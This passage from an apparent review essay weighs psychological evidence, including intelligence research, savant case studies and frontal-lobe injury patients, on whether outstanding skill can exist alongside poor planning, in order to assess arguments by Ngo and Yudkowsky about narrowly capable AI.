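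Kovacs and Conway's own theory, process overlap, gives the executive functions the central role. They argue that a test item requires both specific processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, and general executive processes that many items share. One of their examples is a number series that begins 2, 4, 8. The obvious next number is 16, but the only choices are 9, 12, 14 and 20. To reach the right answer, 14, people have to suppress the doubling rule and look for another (the gaps between the numbers are 2, 4 and 6). The item therefore tests inhibition as well as numerical reasoning.

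Strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another, because a person has to pass every part of an item to answer it. In the theory's mathematical form, the chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each part. Suppose Ann has a 90% chance of passing the spatial part of a puzzle and Ben has a 50% chance. If both have a 95% chance of passing the executive part, Ann will solve the puzzle about 86% of the time and Ben about 48%. If both have only a 30% chance of passing the executive part, the figures fall to 27% and 15%, so poor executive functions mostly hide Ann's spatial talent.

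This predicts that a person who loses a specific ability can still do well on everything that does not need it, while weak executive functions will hurt performance on all tasks except those that make few executive demands. Of the four explanations, this one is most directly about planning. It suggests that a skill can survive alongside poor planning if it has become automatic or follows fixed rules, but not if it involves constantly dropping one approach and trying another. Original research requires much more of this switching than naming the weekday for a date does.

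On this theory, g results from the correlations rather than causing them. Kovacs and Conway compare it to socioeconomic status, which summarises things like income and education but doesn't produce them. They therefore treat IQ as an index of several specific abilities, not as a measure of one general ability (Kovacs and Conway, 2019). *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a reply to their theory, suggests as a compromise that g may be only a summary at the biological level but is probably still a real common trait at the psychological level.

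The explanations are also compatible with each other. Van der Maas and colleagues think a full account may well need to combine a few especially important processes, mutual help, and overlap between tests. The argument about machines depends mostly on how much a very demanding task has in common with general planning, and none of the theories is enough by itself to determine that.

### Planning, executive functions and g

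Some evidence suggests that planning should be closely related to g. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge, from crystallised intelligence, which consists largely of acquired knowledge and skills. Kovacs and Conway report that fluid intelligence correlates almost perfectly with g. In a review of 14 studies, the correlations were 0.93 or higher, although most of the studies were too small to rule out a real difference between the two. General planning also involves new situations, so it is probably closer to fluid intelligence than to a crystallised ability such as vocabulary.

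Complex tests also tend to have higher loadings on g than simple ones. Repeating digits backwards, for example, has a higher loading than repeating them forwards, because people have to rearrange the digits while remembering them. Kovacs and Conway attribute this pattern to the greater executive demands of complex tests. If they are right, studies of simple skills will tend to overstate how separable high ability on harder tasks is from planning.

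The evidence on executive functions is more mixed. *Binet's Error* describes a widely cited model in which inhibition, switching and updating correlate with each other at 0.42 to 0.63. The three are clearly related, but a model that treats them as separate abilities fits the data best. In 2006, the psychologist Naomi Friedman and her colleagues found that, of the three, only updating significantly predicted fluid and crystallised intelligence, as *Intelligence, creativity, and cognitive control* reports.

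That makes it hard to equate intelligence with good planning. Updating helps people track their progress through a plan, but they also have to hold back hasty moves and change course when the plan fails. Someone who is good at updating but bad at the other two could do well on an intelligence test and still plan poorly. Friedman's is only one study, though, and *Investigating the Relation of Intelligence and Executive Functions in Children and Adolescents* describes the findings as rather inconsistent. One reason is that most tests of executive functions also require other abilities.

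The evidence for a correlation with intelligence is best for working memory, which many researchers treat as roughly the same as updating. *Intelligence, creativity, and cognitive control* cites a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) that found an average correlation of 0.48 between the two. When researchers use several tests of each and statistically remove the measurement error, the correlation is considerably higher, though usually still below 1.

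Planning tests seem to correlate less strongly with the other tests. Kovacs and Conway cite relatively low correlations between working-memory tests and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle similar to the Tower of London in which people move discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The Tower of Hanoi also correlates rather weakly with other tests of executive function. Low correlations between single tests can't show whether planning is fairly independent of other abilities or the Tower of Hanoi is a noisy measure of planning.

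A different kind of experiment tests something closer to the weakness that matters for Ngo's argument. The neuroscientist John Duncan and his colleagues showed people two side-by-side streams of letters and digits. People had to read out the letters from one stream and ignore everything else. Near the end of each trial, a plus sign meant that they should watch the right-hand stream from then on, and a minus sign meant the left-hand one. Some people regularly carried on as if the sign had not appeared, even though they could still state the rule at the end of the experiment. Duncan calls this goal neglect. When the experimenters pointed out their errors after each trial, these people performed normally.

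Duncan found that goal neglect was almost universal among people who scored more than one standard deviation below the mean on a test of fluid intelligence (below about 85 on an IQ scale), and very rare among people who scored above the mean. Such tests consist largely of finding patterns, so a person who is good at finding patterns but as forgetful as Ngo's imagined machine seems unusual, at least on tasks that last a few minutes. The result may well not extend to keeping to a goal for a month.

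### Correlations among the most able

In 1927 Spearman proposed that abilities correlate less closely among people of high ability than among people of low ability. He called this the law of diminishing returns (often shortened to SLODR). If it holds, the most intelligent people have more uneven abilities than others, which counts somewhat against the idea that abilities become more even as intelligence approaches Einstein's level.

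Facon (2004) divided children into five age groups and split each group at an IQ of 100. The average correlation between tests ranged from 0.21 to 0.43 among the children with lower IQs, and from 0.14 to 0.22 among those with higher IQs.

Both sets of figures are low partly because splitting the sample lowers correlations. If two normally distributed scores correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, and researchers divide people at the average on one of them, the correlation within each half is only about 0.33. Only the difference between the halves supports Spearman's law. A study of only outstanding people will find weak correlations between their abilities even if the law is false, because selecting them has the same effect as splitting the sample.

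Blum and Holling (2017) conducted the largest review, *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, which covered 408 studies from 106 articles spanning a hundred years. According to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, they confirmed that correlations between abilities tend to fall as g rises, but only a little more than half of the studies directly supported this law. The effect also seems fairly weak. One criticism of the meta-analysis is that it left out recent studies that used newer statistical methods.

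Two studies show why it remains unsettled whether abilities correlate less strongly among more able people, as Spearman's law of diminishing returns holds. In *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, Arden and Plomin (2007) gave British twins four tests at the ages of 7, 9 and 10, with between about 800 and 4,000 children in each analysis. They split the children by their scores on one test and compared the correlations among the other three. The correlations were higher in the low-ability group at every age and in both sexes, but the difference was mostly not statistically significant. *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"* compared groups of 28 and 29 people from the two extremes of ability and found the same correlations in both on tests of perceptual speed, which are easy for everybody. The law seemed to depend on very high correlations among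 people at the extreme low end.

The pattern could also be an artefact. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated test scores in which illness, low motivation or trouble with the language affected some people more than others. Someone who is ill on the day will do badly on every test, so low scores correlate even if the underlying abilities do not. The simulated scores showed Spearman's pattern although the law was not built into the simulation. Sorjonen, Madison and Melin (2021), in *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, analysed four real data sets and found that a statistical dependency pushes two common signs of the law in opposite directions, and concluded that clear support for the law may generally be hard to obtain.

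Process overlap theory gives a reason to expect the law to hold. Weak executive functions limit performance on every test, which produces strong correlations. When executive functions are strong, as when Ann and Ben have a 95% chance of meeting the executive demands, differences in specific talents affect scores more and the correlations are weaker. But able people can have uneven abilities without being poor at anything. Someone whose abilities range from 115 to 150 on an IQ scale has a very uneven profile and is still above average at everything.

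### How often outstanding skill would go with poor planning

The correlation between an ability and planning can be used to estimate how often people who are outstanding in that ability plan badly. About one person in 10,000 is at least 3.72 standard deviations above the mean in a given ability, which is equivalent to an IQ of about 156 or higher.

The calculation assumes joint normality, which means roughly that both abilities follow the bell curve and that the relationship between them is the same at every level. If they correlate at r, people with this level of skill average r × 3.72 standard deviations above the mean in planning, and their planning varies around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). For a correlation of 0.5, the average is 1.86 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Such a person has a 1.6% chance of being a below-average planner, because they would have to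 fall more than 1.86 / 0.87 = 2.15 of these standard deviations below the average for their skill level.

| Correlation between the skill and planning | Average planning, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of below-average planning | Chance of planning at least one standard deviation below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.12 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| 0.7 | 2.60 | 0.01% | 0.00002% |

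These chances are small, but about 800,000 people in the world should be at least this good at any given ability. With a correlation of 0.5, several thousand of them would be below-average planners, and with a correlation of 0.7, a few dozen would be. So people with this combination should exist, though they would be rare unless the correlation is fairly low.

Below-average planning is also a lenient standard for poor planning. Half of all people are below-average planners, and most of them hold down jobs and run households. An AI that planned as well as they do might be harmful, especially if it were superhuman at something else. The last column is closer to what a weak pivotal act would need, but even an AI that planned at one standard deviation below the human mean may be too capable.

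The result is very sensitive to the correlation, which nobody knows precisely for general planning. Measurement error adds to the uncertainty by lowering measured correlations. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.48, the average for working memory and intelligence, and their reliabilities (how consistent each test's scores are when people retake it) are 0.9 and 0.7. The correlation between the underlying abilities is then 0.48 / √(0.9 × 0.7), or about 0.6. This correction lowers the estimated chance of below-average planning from about 2% to about 0.2%.

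The assumption of joint normality is probably wrong in detail, and it is hard to check so far from the average. Only about one person in 10,000 would have this level of skill, so a study of 1,000 people would probably include none. If Spearman's law is true, the correlation is weaker among the most able, and the combination of exceptional skill and poor planning is more common than the table suggests. Duncan's results suggest that it is rarer, because goal neglect almost disappears above the average instead of declining steadily.

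A bigger problem is that the calculation treats everyone as part of one smoothly varying population. A developmental condition or brain injury might raise one ability while lowering another, or leave a skill intact while destroying the ability to plan. Such cases could make the combination of outstanding skill and poor planning much more common than the bell curve predicts. The table's estimate therefore applies better to people without these conditions or injuries.

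### Correlations and mechanisms

Even a very strong correlation between two abilities across people would not show that one mechanism produces both. People with long arms tend to have long legs because the same genes and nutrition affect the growth of both, but somebody who loses a leg keeps both arms.

Someone who is better than most people at vocabulary is probably also better than most at mental rotation, but Kovacs and Conway point out that this doesn't show that the person uses the same ability for both. The correlation describes differences between people, not what happens inside one person. They write that the last survivor of a meteor impact would still have mental abilities but would not have g, the general factor derived from such correlations, because there would be nobody left to differ from.

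A weak correlation does not show that the mechanisms are separate, either, because one ability can depend on another that nearly everyone has enough of. For example, some matrix puzzles require people to tell colours apart. Among people with normal colour vision, small differences in this ability have almost no effect on scores, so colour vision and puzzle-solving would hardly correlate. But people who can't see colour at all would be unable to solve many of these puzzles.

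Weak correlations between skill and planning might therefore be compatible with Yudkowsky's view that both require the same problem-solving patterns. If all healthy people have these patterns in roughly equal measure, the patterns will contribute little to the differences between people. Ngo's view is also compatible with a strong correlation, so choosing between the two views requires studying people in whom one of the abilities is missing or severely impaired.

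## Case reports and group studies of savants

Most savants have had very uneven abilities since early childhood, so a bell curve that fits the general population may not describe them. Their skills fall mainly into a few areas, which Snyder (2009) lists in *Explaining and inducing savant skills* as art, music, calendar calculation, mathematics, and mechanical or spatial skills. Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, asked autistic adults with savant skills what their skills were, and some named several. Memory was the most common, with 26 cases. Art and mathematics had 16 each, and absolute pitch (recognising a note without a reference note) and fluency in different languages had 12 each. Only three people named calendar calculation, the skill researchers have studied most closely.

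Neither list contains anything like running a company or organising other people, although 25 of the cases in the second list are classed as "other". The usual skills either follow fixed rules, as calendar calculation does, or involve copying something, as drawing often does. The psychiatrist Darold Treffert wrote in *The savant syndrome* (2009) that every savant skill is linked to massive memory.

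### Grades and prevalence

Treffert divided savant abilities into three grades: "splinter skills", such as memorising car number plates; "talented", for more developed skills; and "prodigious", the highest. He estimated that there were no more than about a hundred known living prodigious savants. They matter most here, because a machine that was merely better at science than at everything else would be little use for a pivotal act. However, almost all the statistics are about the other two grades.

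The traditional estimate that one autistic person in ten has a savant skill comes from a survey of parents that the psychologist Bernard Rimland published in 1978. In *Savant skills in autism*, Howlin, Goode and colleagues (2009) studied 137 autistic people with an average age of 24. They counted a person as having a savant skill if a parent reported a skill clearly above both the person's general level and the population norm, or if the person scored at least one standard deviation above the population mean on part of a standard intelligence test and at least two above their own average on the other parts. Thirty-nine people (28.5%) met at least one standard. The second standard is fairly lenient, since about 16% of the general population score that high on any given part.

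Intelligence in the group ranged from severe impairment to well above average, but nobody with a non-verbal IQ below 50 met the criteria for a savant skill. Some savants may fit the popular picture of a genius who is otherwise profoundly disabled, but this result implies they are rare.

Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014), in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, found a much higher rate. More than 60% of the 254 people they assessed had an exceptional ability, according to Discover's *evaluating the savant skills that can come with autism*. They counted skills that people had shown earlier in life, such as very early reading, which stops being remarkable once other children catch up. Howlin's participants were also older and probably met a narrower definition of autism.

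Parents can also be mistaken about whether their child is a savant. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*, a large study of autistic children, relied on parents' reports and acknowledges that some of the children it counted as savants may have had no talent that a test would confirm. *Androgyny and atypical sensory sensitivity associated with savant ability*, from 2024, says there are no objective criteria for savants.

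These figures all estimate the share of autistic people who have a special skill, so none of them measures how often people with such a skill plan badly.

### Naming the weekday

A calendar calculator can name the weekday of a given date within seconds, sometimes over a range of centuries. The calendar is so regular that this takes surprisingly little arithmetic.

An ordinary year has 365 days, or 52 weeks and one day, so a date moves forward one weekday each year, or two if a 29 February comes in between. Twenty-eight years normally include seven leap days, so over that period the date moves 28 + 7 = 35 weekdays, which is exactly five weeks, and the calendar repeats. That is why 20 July was a Sunday in both 1969 and 1997. Years such as 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years, break this cycle, but the calendar always repeats after 400 years, which contain exactly 20,871 weeks.

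In any year, some months start on the same weekday. April and July do, because they begin 91 days, or exactly thirteen weeks, apart. There are only 14 possible calendars, because a year can begin on any of seven days and either is or isn't a leap year. Someone who knows the 14 calendars and which one each year uses can give the weekday for any of the more than 36,000 dates in a century.

The Davidson Institute's *extreme precocity* gives an example of a question that the twins George and Charles, two famous calendar calculators, could answer: what day of the week is 6 June in the year 31275? Subtracting 73 cycles of 400 years, the only extra step needed for such a distant year, gives 2075. Subtracting two cycles of 28 years then gives 2019. 6 June 2019 was a Thursday, so 6 June 31275 is also a Thursday.

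Researchers have long disagreed about whether savants calculate in this way or remember. Many savants are poor at arithmetic, and they can seldom explain what they do. But their range often extends beyond any calendar they could have studied, and many take longer over dates further from the present, as they would if those dates needed more calculation, though they may also have practised nearby years more. In 2009, Richard Cowan and Chris Frith tried to separate the two explanations by scanning the brains of two savants. They found more activity in the parietal lobe for both mental arithmetic and dates, and the activity was higher for more remote dates. This is only weak support for calculation, because head movement spoiled one man's arithmetic data. A scan of another savant pointed to brain circuits that people use to retrieve memories.

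*Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* describes FC, a savant who said he thought of Monday as the note C, Tuesday as D, and so on up to B for Sunday. The researchers asked him for the weekdays of ten past and ten future dates, and he made one mistake in each set. They also asked the reverse kind of question, such as which months of 2007 had a Monday the fifth. The answer is February, March and November, which start on the same weekday in every non-leap year. Someone who had only learned a procedure for turning dates into weekdays would find such questions awkward.

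Tes, a magazine for teachers, reported Cowan's comparison of savants with a professor who could also calculate dates. The professor matched the best of them on dates up to the year 820,000, which has the same calendar as 2000. But he struggled to name years in which 1 March was a Wednesday, while the more able savants listed many in order. Cowan still judged that the professor's skill equalled or exceeded theirs.

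The skill therefore doesn't depend on having a disability. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* names two distinguished mathematicians who had it, A. C. Aitken and John Conway, and suggests that it is rare among other people mainly because few are interested in it.

Hughes and colleagues taught autistic adults with savant skills, autistic adults without them, and non-autistic adults without savant skills to name the weekday of a given date. After about 35 minutes, the participants answered roughly 75% of questions correctly, compared with the 14% expected from guessing. The savants were no more accurate than the others, and they were slower. Half an hour's teaching does not enable someone to answer instantly for dates across several centuries, so the result is little evidence about prodigious skill. But it suggests that most people can learn the basic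 method, and that calendar savants may stand out because of how much of their lives they spend on it.

Naming the weekday for a given date needs hardly any planning once someone has the method, so it is unsurprising that a person can do it superbly and still be unable to manage their own affairs.

### Prime numbers and languages

Some savant skills look harder to explain away. The same twins reportedly exchanged 20-digit prime numbers for fun, although they scored between 40 and 50 on IQ tests and could not add. The neurologist Oliver Sacks made the story famous in a 1985 book, in which he changed their names.

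The simplest way to check whether a number is prime is to divide it by every prime up to its square root. For 221, that means trying 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, and 221 turns out not to be prime because it is 13 × 17. For a 20-digit number, it can mean trying more than 400 million primes. Faster methods exist, but they involve long calculations with very large numbers. Sacks wrote that he had checked the shorter numbers in a book that listed primes of up to ten digits. There are about 400 million ten-digit primes, far more than any book could hold. He may have misremembered the book, but nobody can now use the story as evidence of what a human mind can do.

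In 1990 Beate Hermelin and Neil O'Connor published a more modest and better documented case, of a young autistic man who had almost no language. They tested him on recognising primes and factorising numbers, and compared him with a man who had a degree in mathematics. The savant was faster, but he seemed to use much the same method. A fixed procedure is enough for both tasks when the numbers have only a few digits.

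The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied a broader ability in a man they call Christopher. He can read and communicate in about 15 to 20 languages, and picks up new vocabulary and word endings remarkably fast. His scores on non-verbal intelligence tests have mostly fallen between about 40 and 76, though his English vocabulary is above average. He lives in sheltered accommodation because he can't look after himself. He gets lost easily, and poor coordination makes it hard for him to shave or do up buttons.

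Languages are much richer than calendars, and people use them in situations they have never met before. Christopher's skill with languages therefore comes closer than calendar calculation to being both broad and separate from general ability. But it is uneven. In several of his languages, his word order is heavily influenced by English. He translates quickly and word by word, and may continue when the result no longer makes sense.

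Smith and Tsimpli also taught Christopher Epun, a language they had invented. Some of its rules resemble those of real languages, and he learned these well. Others are of kinds that no known language uses. One makes a sentence negative by changing the word order, without adding a word for "not". University students learning Epun for comparison eventually worked this rule out as a puzzle, but Christopher did not. Another rule adds an emphasis marker to the third word of a sentence, whatever that word is, and neither Christopher nor the students worked it out.

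Later, when Christopher learned British Sign Language, he did about as well as other hearing learners in most respects but had great difficulty with signs that show how objects are arranged and move in space.

These failures fit the idea that Christopher has an excellent ability for language and little general problem-solving ability. This supports Ngo's view, since it suggests that a broad skill can develop without much general problem-solving ability. It also supports part of Yudkowsky's case, because Christopher's talent failed when a task took a form it wasn't suited to, and a pivotal act would involve many such tasks.

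### Where the skills come from

If weak planning helps to cause a savant's skill, the combination of the two could be easy to produce. Savants give less reason to expect that combination elsewhere if the two merely occur in the same person. The main theories differ on this point, though their proponents are mostly concerned with other questions.

Snyder's theory is the one that ties savant skill to a loss of control. He argues that everyone's brain holds raw information, such as the exact lengths and angles in a scene, but normally suppresses it in favour of useful labels like "horse". In savants, he says, this top-down inhibition fails, giving them "privileged access" to the details. Snyder has tried to induce savant skills in healthy people with magnetic pulses that temporarily disrupt part of the brain. In one experiment, most of the twelve participants got better at estimating the number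 of dots on a screen. That improvement falls far short of drawing a city from memory, and the inhibition in his theory differs from the kind needed to hold back a hasty move in the Tower of London planning task.

Francesca Happé and Uta Frith attribute much savant skill to weak central coherence, a tendency to take in details rather than the whole. Someone who notices individual dates, notes or lines without being distracted by their meaning has an early advantage in calendar calculation, music or drawing. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities*, which belongs to a related tradition emphasising enhanced perception, proposes that savants are especially good at learning how the elements of one structure match those of another, as FC matched weekdays with notes. Neither theory implies that poor planning improves savant skill.

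Hughes and colleagues found that autistic adults with savant skills scored higher on systemising, the drive to discover the rules of a system, than autistic adults without such skills. Those with savant skills also reported greater sensory sensitivity, more obsessional behaviour and stronger technical and spatial abilities. People who reported more savant skills tended to report stronger technical and spatial abilities. All of these results came from questionnaires, so part of the pattern may reflect how people see themselves.

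Practice must matter too. *What do autistic children who are interested in letters and numbers do*, a study from 2025, suggests that an intense interest can lead a child to give nearly all their time and attention to one kind of material, which then builds the skill. However, Howlin and colleagues found no sign that people with more repetitive behaviours or interests were more likely to have savant skills. Cowan doubted that practice fully explained the skill after following two boys aged five and six who had taken up calendars. They answered calendar questions slowly and over a range of less than ten years, but had already noticed regularities that they could use for dates they had not learned.

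These explanations are hard to distinguish, because a child who enjoys details will spend more time on them, and practice makes anyone better at perceiving them. Brain scans have not helped much yet, because researchers have tentatively linked savant skills to more brain tissue in one case and less in another. In *A case study of a multiply talented savant*, Wallace, Happé and Giedd (2009) examined GW, an autistic man who draws and calculates dates. One region of his parietal cortex was thicker than in a comparison group, which they thought might reflect his skills. *Brain development of a school-aged boy with autism spectrum condition*, a 2024 case report, describes an eight-year-old boy with intellectual and language difficulties who can multiply three-digit and even four-digit numbers within 20 seconds. He had less grey matter than other children in regions associated with arithmetic,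 and the researchers suggested that this might explain his talent because those regions had matured early.

### Reproduction and invention

A common view is that savants reproduce more than they invent, which, if true, would make them poor evidence about machines that do original science. Some well-known cases fit this view. Alonzo Clemons can sculpt a perfect copy of an animal in under 20 minutes after seeing it briefly on television, and Stephen Wiltshire, who draws cityscapes from memory, is nicknamed the "human camera". Crane, Pring and colleagues (2011), in *Executive functions in savant artists with autism*, mention earlier findings that savant artists vary their themes less than might be expected, but add that this is also true of some non-autistic artists.

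Some savants create original work as well as reproduce what they have learned. Thomas Wiggins, a blind pianist known to nineteenth-century audiences as "Blind Tom", could play thousands of pieces, many of them his own. Hermelin and her colleagues studied a savant who wrote poetry. In 1987 they also asked five musical savants to continue tunes, compose and improvise, and the savants did better than a group of children who had taken music lessons.

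In *Numbers and Letters*, Pring and Hermelin (2002) asked a calendar savant to work out rules connecting letters with numbers, a task he had never practised, and compared him with a departmental secretary and a professor of mathematics. He mastered the rules easily, and they concluded that his mental flexibility extended beyond calendars. However, the materials were still ordered series of symbols, much like a calendar. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* similarly describes savants as creative masters of the rules in their field who do not simply memorise its contents.

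So savants can produce new things, at least within a well-defined medium. Improvising a tune means combining familiar elements in a style the musician knows thoroughly, and a listener can judge the result within a minute. Scientists, by contrast, often have to decide what to look for and discard an approach after months of work. None of the studies described here tested savants on anything like that.

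### Planning and executive functions

Crane and colleagues said that no one had directly studied executive functions in autistic savants before. They recruited nine autistic savant artists aged 23 to 43. An independent examiner judged the artists' work good enough for entry to art school, so they were clearly talented but not necessarily prodigious. The researchers matched each artist by age, sex and IQ with an autistic adult who had no artistic talent and with someone from a third group, made up almost entirely of non-autistic adults with moderate learning difficulties. The savants' average IQ was about 84 on both a vocabulary test and a test of matrix puzzles.

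In one task, design fluency, people had four minutes to invent and draw as many abstract patterns as they could, without scribbling, drawing real objects or repeating themselves. They then had another four minutes to do the same with exactly four lines in each pattern. The examiner warned them about mistakes, so the task also tested how well they could monitor what they were doing.

The other was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. People sort cards by colour, shape or number, but the examiner tells them only whether each choice is right. After six correct choices in a row, the rule changes without warning, and they have to notice the change and find the new rule. The version here used 48 cards and ended early for anyone who completed six such runs.

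| Average result | Savant artists | Autistic adults without artistic talent | Adults with learning difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns drawn | 29.4 | 12.3 | 27.6 |
| Patterns that followed the rules | 57% | 38% | 57% |
| Patterns that repeated earlier ones or were scribbles | 27% | 29% | 27% |
| Card runs completed, out of six | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Cards placed wrongly | 17.2 | 21.9 | 17.4 |

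The researchers concluded that savant artists' executive functions are spared within drawing but not outside it. The savants' lead over the other autistic adults in the number of patterns was large and statistically significant. Their lead in following the rules is less certain than the researchers suggest. The test statistic was 2.07, just below the 2.12 required for significance in a two-sided test with two groups of nine, and the researchers had made no prediction about the savants that would justify a one-sided test.

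The card test can't support the second half of the conclusion. The savants also did better than the other autistic adults on this test, completing one more run on average. With groups this small, a real difference of that size would be statistically significant only about one time in six. The test also didn't distinguish the two groups without artistic talent, so it may have been too hard or too noisy to reveal any difference.

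The averages also don't show what any one savant could do. Scores on the card test varied so much that some of the artists must have done well and others very badly.

Neither task really tests planning. Inventing patterns takes fluency and sorting cards takes switching, but neither requires working out a sequence of moves that leads to a distant goal. Savants rarely need to erase anything when they draw, which might be more direct evidence of planning, or might mean only that they don't notice mistakes. Nadia, an autistic girl with severe language difficulties who drew exceptionally well, would start anywhere on the page and often run off the edge. Crane and colleagues point out that this hardly suggests careful planning. An artist who copies a precise image or sequence of movements may not need an overall plan.

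The case of GW adds little on this question. *A case study of a multiply talented savant* lists memory, mental calculation and visuospatial processing among his strengths, but not planning. Parts of his prefrontal cortex, on which planning depends heavily, were thinner than in the comparison group. But cortex also becomes thinner as healthy people grow up, so this doesn't show that he planned badly.

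Several studies have found that savants have strong working memory. *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants with autism* (2017) reports highly superior working memory in children with savant skills, who also scored higher than children without such skills on tests of analysis. In 2012, Emily Bennett and Pamela Heaton questioned 125 families about autistic children's talents. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary of their study, *Is talent in autism spectrum disorders associated with a specific cognitive*, the talents were associated with strong working memory and focused attention. *A Savant Case from Turkey* (Bicakci, Köksal and Baloğlu, 2021) describes a calendar calculator who scored 85 overall on intelligence tests and had excellent working memory but a limited attention span.

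The working memory results make a general executive deficit unlikely in these savants, because working memory is closely related to updating, one of the executive functions. They also suggest that learning a demanding skill may develop one component of planning, or depend on already having it. The savants could still plan poorly, since switching between tasks or choosing goals could fail separately.

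A savant's IQ score can also depend heavily on the test. In 2007, Michelle Dawson and her colleagues gave 38 autistic children two intelligence tests. The children scored, on average, about 30 percentile points higher on matrix puzzles than on a standard test that relies more on spoken instructions and answers. An IQ of 60 on the standard test may therefore be much too low an estimate of a savant's reasoning ability. This is less of a problem for Crane's study, which used matrix puzzles.

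Savants' everyday lives provide more striking evidence of poor planning, but it is harder to interpret. *Islands of Genius* (Scientific American Mind, 2003) reports that Kim Peek, who had memorised a vast number of books, depended on his father for many daily needs. People may need such help because of poor coordination, anxiety or trouble with language. They may also have had little practice at running their own lives because others have always done it for them. Poor planning might explain why Christopher gets lost, but it does not explain his trouble with buttons.

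The known cases are also a biased sample. Happé and Frith (2009), in *The beautiful otherness of the autistic mind*, note that extraordinary talent has become a standard part of popular accounts of autism, although researchers have studied it less than other features. A man who can barely speak but can name the weekday of any date in history is more likely to end up in a journal or a film than one who has the same skill and holds an office job. The definition of a savant adds to this bias by excluding people like Aitken and Conway, who were distinguished mathematicians as well as calendar calculators.

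## Brain injuries that separate planning from other abilities

Adults with brain injuries, unlike most savants, can be compared with how they were before. The most useful cases here are patients who still did well on tests but could no longer manage their lives. The best known is EVR, a man Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985.

### EVR

EVR had been happily married, with two children, and was a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*. At 35 he had surgery for a brain tumour, which left damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, roughly the lower middle part of the front of the brain. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that he then became unreliable and disorganised and lost his work, started an ill-advised business and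 went bankrupt. His marriage ended, a new relationship soon failed, and he moved in with his parents. Yet he scored normally or better on virtually every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and executive function. His scores were so good that people thought he was faking his problems, but his behaviour had still not recovered eight years later.

The evidence that EVR planned badly comes from his biography, not from a test, and keeping a job takes more than planning. Schneider and Koenigs report that people with damage in this region often have blunted emotions, little tolerance for frustration and little insight into their own condition. Someone who no longer minds being unemployed may lose a job even if he can still plan well. Similarly, a machine that was indifferent to its own future could still write an excellent plan for anyone who asked, and Yudkowsky thinks much of the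 danger lies in the plan itself.

It is also unclear how much high ability EVR kept outside of tests. Ngo hopes for a system that does outstanding work but could not run its own affairs. EVR did well on the tests, but his work deteriorated along with the rest of his life, which fits Yudkowsky's view at least as well as Ngo's.

### Two open-ended tests

In most tests, the examiner decides what the person should do and when to stop. Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess thought this might be why some patients with frontal injuries do well on tests and badly in everyday life. According to *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, they noted that standard tests rarely require people to organise their behaviour for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks, and they devised two tests that do.

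The Six Elements test consists of three simple tasks, each in two parts. *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke* describes a version in which the tasks are picture naming, arithmetic and dictation. Time is limited, and a rule governs switching, usually by forbidding people to do both parts of the same task in a row. The score depends on how many of the six parts a person attempts while keeping to the rules. People get no signal to move on, so someone who does arithmetic brilliantly until the time runs out has attempted only one of the six parts.

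The Multiple Errands test takes place in a real shopping centre. People get a list of simple and complicated errands, and have to find their way around and deal with whoever they meet. Examiners look for inefficiency and broken rules.

Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, gave both tests to three people with head injuries that involved the prefrontal cortex. All three had severe difficulties, typically because they spent too long on one task. But they scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on other tests of frontal function. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and low motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind later unless something in front of them prompted it.

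This is quite close to the machine Ngo imagined, which is very good at finding patterns but loses track of what it is doing. It also resembles goal neglect, which Duncan found to be very rare among people with above-average fluid intelligence. If the three patients' intelligence was intact, an injury can produce a combination that hardly ever occurs in healthy people. However, the tests lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and only two of the three patients did well on the other frontal tests.

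Larger studies have since linked the problem to the region that EVR lost. Schneider and Koenigs cite a 2007 study that associated failure on the errands specifically with ventromedial damage. In other experiments, patients with such damage struggled to make a workable plan for saving money, and found fewer suitable options when searching for an apartment, despite taking longer. When asked what someone could do about an angry friend at a party, or a restaurant bill they couldn't pay, the patients thought of fewer valid options than the comparison groups did. These results are some evidence against the idea that EVR had merely stopped caring, because suggesting what to do about a hypothetical bill doesn't take much motivation.

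Some people fail these tests even though they can make good plans. *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* includes a study in which patients with damage to the left frontal lobe did badly on an adapted Six Elements test. The abstract attributes this to breaking the rules while following a plan, rather than to choosing a poor strategy. A machine with only that weakness could still produce dangerous plans if Soares is right that a plan can be dangerous whoever carries it out.

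Ventromedial damage also seems to make people's choices less coherent. Someone who prefers one item to a second, and the second to a third, should choose the first over the third, but Schneider and Koenigs cite evidence that patients do this less consistently than healthy people. If some of these patients are as intelligent as EVR, their inconsistency is evidence against the idea that high intelligence guarantees coherence. But Yudkowsky's claim was about how minds improve, and an injury may well undo something that normally comes with improvement.

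Severe frontal damage does not always have such effects. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with an injury like that of Gage, who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848 but whose conduct changed radically. Researchers tested E.L. over eight years and found that his intellectual and social abilities were largely intact and his working life had not declined. The paper suggests that his brain had compensated for the one-sided damage, and that this became visible only when he had to do several things at once.

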